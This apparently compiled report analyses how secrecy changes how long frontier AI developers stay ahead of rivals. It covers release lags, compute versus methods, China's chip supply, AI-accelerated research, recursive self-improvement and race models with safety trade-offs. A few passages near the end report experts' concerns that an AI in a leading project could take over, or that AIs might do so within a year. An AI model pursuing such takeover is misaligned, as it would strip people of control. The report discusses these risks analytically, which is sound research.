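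In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that help explain o1's advantage. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The improvement therefore came mainly from reinforcement learning, not from a stronger starting model.

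OpenAI's partial secrecy about its training method kept DeepSeek from matching o1's performance for about four months after OpenAI announced the model. The true lead was longer, because OpenAI had the model before announcing it.

R1 may also have been less useful than its scores implied. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

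Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 140.5, almost matching o1. Yet Anthropic's rate of progress did not double until late that year, more than a year after OpenAI's did. nostalgebraist suspects that this was when Anthropic began to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, while others credit AI coding assistants. If nostalgebraist is right, rivals can match a single result within months but may need much longer to match the leader's rate of progress.

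Kimi K3 did well on leaderboards, and Cloutier and colleagues judged that it and GLM-5.3 could also do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. But when Epoch's researchers gave six AI models 11 tasks from their own jobs, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, while the best closed models did fairly well on those. Distillation may explain some of this difference, if Chinese developers were more successful at copying the skills that benchmarks test than at copying other skills.

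K3's 95-day lag also leaves out Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, because Raschka counted only models that the public could use.

### What release dates miss

Companies normally keep their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. His charts included three models that Anthropic had not released, which allow a rare comparison between public and internal models. 机器之心 gives these scores on Anthropic's index:

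| Date in 2026 | Best internal model shown | A released Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) |

Fable 5.2 still scored below the internal model from September. The internal models improved by about 3.5 points a month, so the 6.9-point difference in November equaled about two months of progress.

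OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, 3 points behind Fable 5.2 and almost 10 points behind Anthropic's best internal model. At that pace, the gaps equal a little under a month and nearly three months. The second comparison is unfair to OpenAI, which had a stronger internal model that Anthropic could not test. Even the first may favor Anthropic, because it ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

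The correction depends on how long each company holds its models back:

true lead = lag between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay.

If Anthropic had a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro two months before releasing it, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro two weeks after finishing it, Anthropic's lead was about 110 days, not the 64 days between the releases. If both companies waited two months, the lead was 64 days. Release dates are therefore most misleading when one company becomes more secretive than the others, which is the case this report considers.

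### Computing power or methods?

A developer can be ahead because it used more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, or because it used better methods. Secrecy protects only the methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with data on 809 models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated

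ln[*y* / (1 − *y*)] = constant + *β* log₁₀ *c* + period effect + developer effect + model effect,

where *y* is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after a correction for guessing, and *c* is its training compute. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures what one company does consistently better than others, and the model effect is whatever remains.

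Their estimate of *β* is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Dividing any other effect by *β* converts it into an equivalent increase in compute. Shared progress over the period, for example, had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, a change of 2.5 on the equation's scale.

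| Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Difference between the individual models | −1.3 |

The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. On this estimate, OpenAI's consistent advantage over Meta was equivalent to only a little over twice the compute, while OpenAI's model used about 5,000 times as much as Meta's.

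Methods mattered more for small models. Some developers needed as little as 1/61 of the compute that small, lesser-known developers needed to reach the same score. Nvidia and Microsoft were the most efficient, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. OpenAI's estimated advantage was tenfold, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to several hundred times. The study is therefore good evidence that some companies have valuable methods, but it reveals very little about how valuable OpenAI's and Anthropic's secrets are.

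Besides secrets, the developer effect that Mertens and colleagues measure includes better data and the use of a stronger model as a teacher, so a company could score well partly by distilling someone else's model. Within a single company, the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. Part of this gap may be error in the data, but it suggests that a company with good methods does not get the same benefit from them every time.

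The study has important limits. It relies mainly on one benchmark, though a mathematics test gave similar results. It leaves out ten reasoning models such as o1, and frontier progress appeared to depend less on compute when they were added. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute by multiplying a model's number of weights by the number of text fragments it learned from, then by six. For the big closed models, both numbers are outsiders' estimates. Compute remained the main factor when they dropped those models, but the comparison with GPT-4.5 depends on such an estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9, and GPT-4.5 was less wasteful than it appears.

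### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that these included models that set new performance records. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If both numbers are right, Anthropic trained better models than GPT-4.5 with less than a fortieth of the compute.

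The word "most" allows exceptions, however. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan was also arguing that governments should not rely on training compute to decide which models to regulate, and his figures support that argument. But he can see Anthropic's compute records, which Mertens and colleagues could not.

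Outside research also finds rapid progress in methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that developers get about six times as much out of the same compute each year. As Fogelson and colleagues explain, Ho's team combined many benchmarks by assuming that a single underlying ability determines each model's chance of success on each test. The study by Mertens and colleagues implies shared progress of roughly three- to fourfold a year. That figure excludes improvements specific to one company or model, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

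### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Mertens and colleagues explain differences among hundreds of models, some of which used over a thousand times as much compute as others, so compute was bound to matter a great deal. Kaplan describes changes over time at one rich company. Neither directly compares two frontier developers with similar amounts of compute, where methods would have to explain most of any lead.

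The study's data also end just as developers were starting to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's o3, but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index, 149 to 137. A study that treats GPT-4.5 as the frontier and leaves out o3 will probably underestimate how much methods contributed.

The value of a new method also depends on how much compute a developer has. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods do little for small models and much more for large ones. In its hypothetical example, a method saves 10 percent of the compute at a small scale but makes a large model four times as efficient. The equation above cannot represent this because it gives each developer the same proportional advantage at every scale. A secret method of this kind is worth much more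 to a rival with many chips than to one with few.

Developers also need compute to discover methods. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though single training runs can be fairly small. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling research compute alone makes progress about 37 percent faster.

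If Mertens and colleagues are right about the frontier, a developer's secrets protect it less than its ability to buy chips does, which supports Christiano's case for selling. If Kaplan is right, secrets matter more, because a rival that learned them would not need an enormous training run to use them. But rapid progress makes each secret go out of date sooner.

Suppose a secret makes the leader's compute go *M* times as far, and a rival that never learns it multiplies its effective compute by *g* each year. The secret then adds 12 × ln *M* / ln *g* months to the leader's lead.

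| What the secret is worth in compute | Lead if only the rival's methods improve, sixfold a year | Lead if its training compute also grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| Fourfold | 9.3 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenfold | 15.4 months | 8.7 months |

If a developer and its rival have the same number of chips, the developer's secrets together need to make its compute go only about 1.6 to 2.2 times as far to give it a three-month lead, similar to those Raschka measured. To stay a year ahead, it would need secrets that make its compute go at least six times as far.

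### Chips in China and the United States

Chinese developers have fewer chips than American developers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that Horinger had as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

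Electricity figures make the United States and China look much closer, but they cover all kinds of data centers and don't account for Chinese chips being less powerful. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data centers by the end of 2026 and that China has over 24. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

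Whether Horinger is big enough depends on whose compute figures are right. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, if its owner used it for nothing else, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A run as large as the estimate for GPT-4.5 would take almost four years there, compared with just over three months at Colossus 2.

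If training a frontier model takes only 10²⁶ operations, a shortage of chips would not stop a Chinese developer that knew American methods from training one, although it would limit how many experiments the developer could run and how many customers it could serve. American developers would then have more reason to protect their methods. If training takes forty times as many operations, the chip shortage gives American developers considerable protection even when their methods leak.

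The measured lags fit the lower figure better. A rival with a fourteenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be about ten months behind if its effective compute grew 24-fold a year (last column of the table), but Moonshot was two to three months behind. Amazon, which can easily buy American chips, was almost six months behind with Ergo.

However, comparing data centers inside China with those in the United States exaggerates the difference, because Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026. That is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2's, though many companies share the rented chips.

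In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies moved to cut off smuggled chips, rented computing and distillation at the same time. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, offers a rough forecast that this could lengthen the American lead to nine months, from between three and six. The restrictions could also help show what the lead depends on. If they work and Chinese developers remain about three months behind, their own methods must be better than American officials have assumed.

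## Whether AI that does AI research makes a lead decisive

If a developer keeps a model that can do AI research private, its rivals have less to copy and must do their own research with weaker tools. In Kokotajlo's correction to the hoarding model, time leads shrink because most new ideas are public and help leader and follower equally. A private research tool speeds up only its owner, so it could lengthen a lead that would otherwise shrink. Recursive self-improvement would strengthen this effect, because each model would also help build its replacement.

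### How much AI speeds up research now

The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks studying data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

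These estimates are rough. The speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the benchmark analysis, and it is 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models are rapidly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

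Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." So Anthropic considers knowledge of how AI speeds up its research worth hiding from rivals, and outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

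Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. A model's capabilities depend on both methods and training compute. If only methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the pace. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labor. If experiments and labor matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate of the required labor speedup to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

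The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, attributes a 1.7-fold speedup to AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a withheld research tool helps its developer today. One version of the group's forecast assumes that the research speedup from AI rose from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November. At that rate, a model two months newer makes research about 12 percent faster. A developer whose researchers always had models two months newer than its rivals' would add about a month and a half to its lead each year. If its rivals had no AI help, it would add more than eight months. Rivals at the frontier have their own internal models, so the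 smaller figure is more realistic for them.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, some of the advantage comes from buying chips and does not depend on keeping a model secret. Tadepalli adds that automating AI research may not lead straight to superintelligence, because progress in other fields may require data that AI researchers cannot easily collect.

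### When improvement feeds on itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a test for whether improvements in AI amplify themselves. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*.

Here *a* is how strongly a better model would raise research productivity if researchers could use all of its help, *χ* is the share of that help that survives testing and training and reaches the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is 6, *χ* is one half and *σ* is 2, then *R* is 1.5. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles when *R* is above 1, and its effect fades when *R* is below 1.

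Even when *R* is above 1, amplification takes time, because the developer has to build each improvement into a new model before it can help with the next. If *R* is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small extra gain in capability grows by at most 50% every six months, however many chips the developer has.

If two developers are identical except that one starts later, both follow the same path and the time lead stays constant. The capability gap between them, however, depends on the ratio *R*. It widens if *R* is above 1, because each developer speeds up as it advances, and narrows if *R* is below 1, because each slows down. Self-amplification therefore does not lengthen a time lead by itself. The time lead grows only if the leader's feedback is stronger than the follower's, for instance because the leader has a better research model or uses its results more efficiently.

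Fast progress does not prove that *R* is above 1, because a developer can also move fast if it has many chips and good staff. A developer that has just passed the threshold may still progress at an ordinary pace. *R* can also fall as a line of research runs out of good ideas. The leader reaches that point first and slows down, which lets followers narrow the gap until somebody finds a new approach.

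### Developers that improve one another

Burtsev also shows that a whole field can be self-amplifying even when no single developer is, because one company's advance can help a second company, whose work then helps the first.

Suppose three equal developers each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own research and get another 0.2 from each of the other two. The field's *R* is then 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, so improvements amplify themselves. If one developer stops sharing but keeps learning from the others, the two that still share reach only 0.9, and the secretive developer has only its own 0.7. Improvements no longer amplify themselves anywhere in the field. The secretive developer may still gain on its rivals, but it has ended a process that was speeding up its own research too.

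Burtsev simulates three ways of organizing the field and reports how many years pass before any developer first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI.

| Scenario | First general intelligence | First superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 years | 16.5 years |
| Open exchange | 9.8 years | 12.6 years |
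| Global competition with more research effort | 9.0 years | 13.4 years |

In the closed scenario, the leading laboratory starts with an *R* of exactly 1 and the others start below it. Little knowledge passes between the laboratories, and the leader gradually widens its lead. Yet it reaches superintelligence four years later than the first developer in the open scenario, even though the open field puts in 20 percent less research effort and has longer development cycles.

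Burtsev chose all these values for illustration and based the time scale on surveys in which experts expected general intelligence around 2050. The dates are therefore not forecasts, and weaker sharing in the open scenario would have produced a different ranking. But the comparison identifies a risk that a hoarder will get further ahead of the rivals it knows about and still lose to a group elsewhere that shares its work.

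### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to put numbers on the loop. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without any more staff or chips. Their condition is

(return to research) × (effect of better models on research effort) × (effect of better methods on models) > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because methods and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling the efficiency of methods adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points has to roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

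Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even if it were right, each additional point would have raised the engineers' productivity by only 9 percent. The loop would then have about 60 percent of the strength it needs.

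They published in September, before METR's report. The newer claim of a twelvefold speedup does not clearly change the answer. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the threshold only if models gained fewer than about eight points over the same period. They probably gained more than eight, since Anthropic's internal models were gaining about 3.5 points a month on a similar index this autumn.

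In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) nevertheless thinks the loop is stronger than he used to. Better models have increased research labor faster than he expected, and a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet stopped the pace of progress from doubling. He still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later. Some of the recent speedup may have come from progress becoming easier, which would lower the 15 percent threshold.

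Cunningham and colleagues also describe a loop like Christiano's, in which sales pay for better models. Its strength adds to that of the research loop. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, a company that sells its models needs only another 0.4 from revenue to reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. A company that sells nothing has to reach it through research alone, unless investors make up the difference. Secrecy could therefore keep a developer below the threshold while an equally skilled seller crosses it.

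An acceleration might also be confined to work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. A developer could then be far ahead in those fields and only slightly ahead in others. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power, but they do not estimate how large.

### Starting a year late

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that postpones capabilities research to work on safety first. The model includes no rival developer, but the same arithmetic applies to a rival that starts late.

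Let *K*(*t*) be a developer's computing at time *t*, growing at rate *G*, and let *x* be the share it would normally give to capability research. A developer that starts *τ* months late can use the smaller share *xe*^(−*Gτ*), because

*xe*^(−*Gτ*) × *K*(*τ* + *u*) = *xK*(*u*).

A developer that starts *τ* months late, but has as much research computing at each stage as an on-time developer had, reaches every milestone *τ* months later. In Gan's scenario, computing quadruples each year and developers normally use half of it for research. A developer that starts a year late can therefore follow the same path using one eighth of its computing, or half if it has only a quarter as much computing as the leader.

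The time lead on this path is constant, but the capability gap is not. Gan's scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends, 18 months later at full speed, with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Research with the final model is ten times as fast as with the first, for the same computing. If quadrupling research computing doubles the speed of research, followers are this far along Gan's capability scale:

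| Follower's lag | Progress when the leader is halfway | Progress when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25 percent | 41 percent |
| 8 months | 12 percent | 21 percent |
| 12 months | 4 percent | 10 percent |

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. On these assumptions, the runner-up would be less than halfway when the leader finished, but it would finish only four to eight months later.

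A late rival need not hold back seven eighths of its computing, however. Suppose it starts a year late, has as much computing as the leader at every date, and also gives half of it to research. Because it does its research when chips are more plentiful, it finishes only about 5 months after the leader, so the lead shrinks by more than half without any leak.

In this example, withholding the leader's final model adds about 3 months to the lead. The late rival works with its own models until it finishes, and these are weaker than the leader's. If the leader sold access to its final model as soon as it had one, and the rival could use it fully for research, the rival would finish about 2 months behind.

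### How large a lead would be decisive

Kokotajlo's estimate of how large a lead has to be to be decisive comes from military history. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has a roughly 90 percent chance of winning. On that scale, Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the world of 1910. He noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that small, technically advanced countries had often beaten much larger empires. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier.

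If the AI transition is 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead then is equivalent to a lead of 0.3 to 3 years in AI. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He called the comparison an argument by analogy and said he was not a historian.

By this rule, a three-month lead is too short even at 100 times the speed, but six months would be enough at 60 times and a year at 30 times. American frontier developers are usually a few months apart, while Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The conjecture is therefore more plausible for the United States' lead over China than for one American company's lead over another.

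The historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country 30 years ahead also had 30 more years to build factories and ships and train soldiers. An AI developer that is 30 years ahead only in design still needs somebody to do all of that. Suppose AI makes design 100 times as fast but only doubles the speed of factories. A lead of 0.3 years is then worth 30 years of design but only about seven months of production. Kokotajlo's rule assumes that the whole economy speeds up, but automating AI research might at first speed up little besides software.

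Chips could hold the leader back in the same way. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as general intelligence. A developer with no spare capacity that tripled its computing power every year would need just over four years to get that much. Its rivals could continue their own research while it waited.

Some forms of power don't require manufacturing. A model that finds software flaws far faster than anyone can fix them could do damage within days, at least to targets that depend on computers. A lead of a few months might matter more in cyberattacks than in anything that involves ships or aircraft. But one successful attack would not amount to control of the world, and it would show everyone who was ahead.

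### Companies and states

All of Kokotajlo's historical examples are countries. Christiano thought a major power might gain a decisive lead but doubted that a company could. A state already has an army and can tax an entire economy to pay for research. A company depends on courts, power stations and data centers that a government can control, and the government can also tax it or take it over.

The US government has already shown that it will intervene. In 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger a release and temporarily imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Both steps fell far short of seizing a company, but officials took them in response to models far weaker than one that could threaten the state.

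Secrecy might delay such a response, since a government cannot react to an advance it does not know about. But an advance would be hard to hide completely, because the data centers are visible from space and dozens of employees have talked to reporters about unreleased models.

Kokotajlo replied to Christiano that a company might capture a state. It could do so without defeating an army if officials came to rely on its models for defense and intelligence and stopped acting against its wishes. Cunningham and colleagues mention the related danger that rapid technological change could briefly give political elites enough power to capture institutions. Neither argument establishes how likely this is. If a company did capture a state, it would have the state's resources, and Christiano's reason for treating companies differently would no longer apply. The same would be true if the state seized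 the company, although different people would be in charge.

Christiano has since become much more worried about AI itself. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. Kokotajlo's main worry in 2019 was also that an AI in the leading project might take over. A government's power over companies offers less protection against this, because a government that seized the company would acquire the same uncontrolled model.

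### How rivals could respond

Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its best researchers, China could probably steal the method behind it, and perhaps the weights. A rival with the weights and enough chips could run the same automated researchers as the leader, erasing most of the leader's head start.

Rivals could also try to slow the leader down. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post about a longer report of the same name, examines how well this might work. It describes a simulated contest between a leader and a follower in AI capabilities, use of AI in the economy, and computing infrastructure. The leader's advantage counts as decisive when its income is 100 times the follower's and the gap is still growing.

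In 4,000 runs with different assumptions, the lead became decisive in between 40 and 60 percent, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment adjusted. These percentages depend on which assumptions the author chose to include, so they are not probabilities. In 96 percent of the decisive cases, better AI sped up further AI progress. In 82 runs, the leader won without that speedup, nearly always by spending its income on computing power more quickly than the follower could.

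Even the route through AI research took a median of about 10 years, though some runs took only three. Both periods are much longer than any lead a frontier developer has today, so the initial lead had to reinforce itself for years before it became decisive.

The follower could try to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to computing. When it did this after the leader's income had reached five times its own, it prevented a decisive outcome in over 90 percent of the cases that depended on accumulated wealth, but in only 12 percent of those driven by AI research. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late.

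The follower in these simulations responds only once it notices the gap in income. A developer that keeps its best model for research earns little from it, so a rival that watches income would respond too late. But the developer would also give up money it could spend on more computing, so its advantage would have to come almost entirely from AI that improves AI.

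## What secrecy does to the race between developers

If secrecy makes leads last longer, being first is worth more, so every developer has more reason to hurry and skimp on safety. Secrecy also leaves rivals unsure how far along a secretive developer is. They may rush to catch a developer that is behind them, or take their time because they don't know they are behind.

Researchers have modeled both effects as games in which a disaster hurts every developer. They disagree about whether secrecy makes the race more dangerous, mainly because their models differ in what developers hide and whether developers can react to one another.

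### Knowing where rivals stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. In its model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

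For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) and range of capability (*µ*) | Teams don't know even their own capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 3 | 0 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |

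Secretive developers are closest to the case in which each team knows only its own capability. In the second row, secrecy halves the risk. A leader that can see the runner-up's capability cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. If capabilities are private, a team takes risks only when its own capability is low, and a weak team can win only if the other team is weak too. In the last row, openness reduces the risk instead, because teams mind losing less and a leader needs only a modest lead to feel safe.

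In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival is

1 / (1 + exp[−*m*(*k* − *k*(rival))]),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is high, a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

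When states can see each other's progress, they compete less if they are far apart but take fewer precautions if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In the example they plot, public information is more dangerous than secrecy when *m*, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. At about that value, a state has a 65 percent chance of winning with a net lead of 0.1, which is a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all its precautions.

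Historical examples suggest that secrecy can either drive a race or help avoid one. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged this belief. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. Here secrecy drove a race that accurate information might have slowed. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the news started a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, but he sped it up after the launch. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to match them.

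These cases show that both effects are possible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so we can't tell from them which is more common. For AI, much depends on what developers think they are racing for. First place changed hands within months in 2026, so a small lead does not seem to settle the commercial contest, and openness about capabilities would probably make that contest safer. But if developers expect that the first company to automate its research will gain a decisive advantage, they will behave as if *m* were very high, and news that a rival is close could be dangerous.

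### Sharing the research itself

A developer can reveal how capable its best model is without revealing how it built the model. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats these as different kinds of openness and worries most about developers sharing their science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then reach the frontier, and the leader has less time to spare.

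Suppose an AI needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer eight months ahead can do this work and still be first, but one only two months ahead would lose its lead by doing it, possibly to someone less careful. The same applies to a safety measure that makes an AI slower or less capable. Bostrom adds that in a large enough group of competitors, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

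He thinks developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, which could build trust. He thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He also suggests that early openness does little harm, because whatever a developer publishes long before the final stage would have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore publish at first and become secretive later. But rivals who expect this have no reason to believe that the developer will share the benefits of advanced AI, and a believable promise to share them would give rivals less reason to rush.

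*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing research. In its model, three equally capable labs compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. A catastrophe at any one lab ruins all three. When each lab keeps its findings to itself, they take 18 months to go from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, the transition in Gan's earlier scenario. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent.

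The difference comes from what a lab weighs when it considers waiting another month. A racing lab waits only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. Under the common rule it is only 0.25 percent. Nobody gains an advantage by hurrying, and the labs count all of the danger they create instead of a third each.

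If every lab publishes every finding immediately, the labs slow to the same 69-month pace even without a rule. No lab can get ahead, so there is no lead to race for. Each lab's research also advances the frontier they all share, so each lab bears the full hazard its research adds.

The 18 months is an assumption, however. Gan took it, along with the 75 percent, from an example by the AI Futures Project, and chose *κ* so that racing labs would move at that speed. Only the 69 months is a result, and it depends on how effective safety research is. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If safety research achieved nothing, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

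The slow pace would also be almost a halt, with labs devoting just 0.06 percent of their computing to making models more capable. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best outcome would be a 30-month transition with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

According to Gan, real openness falls short of the ideal because developers publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. Even a short delay restores some of the competition. A lab that publishes three months late and uses the time to get three months ahead raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 39 percent.

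Partial openness could make the race more dangerous. In Gan's main calibration, the chance that racing labs cause a catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. If published code lets a fourth lab reach the frontier while all four hide their latest findings, the race becomes more crowded, as Bostrom feared.

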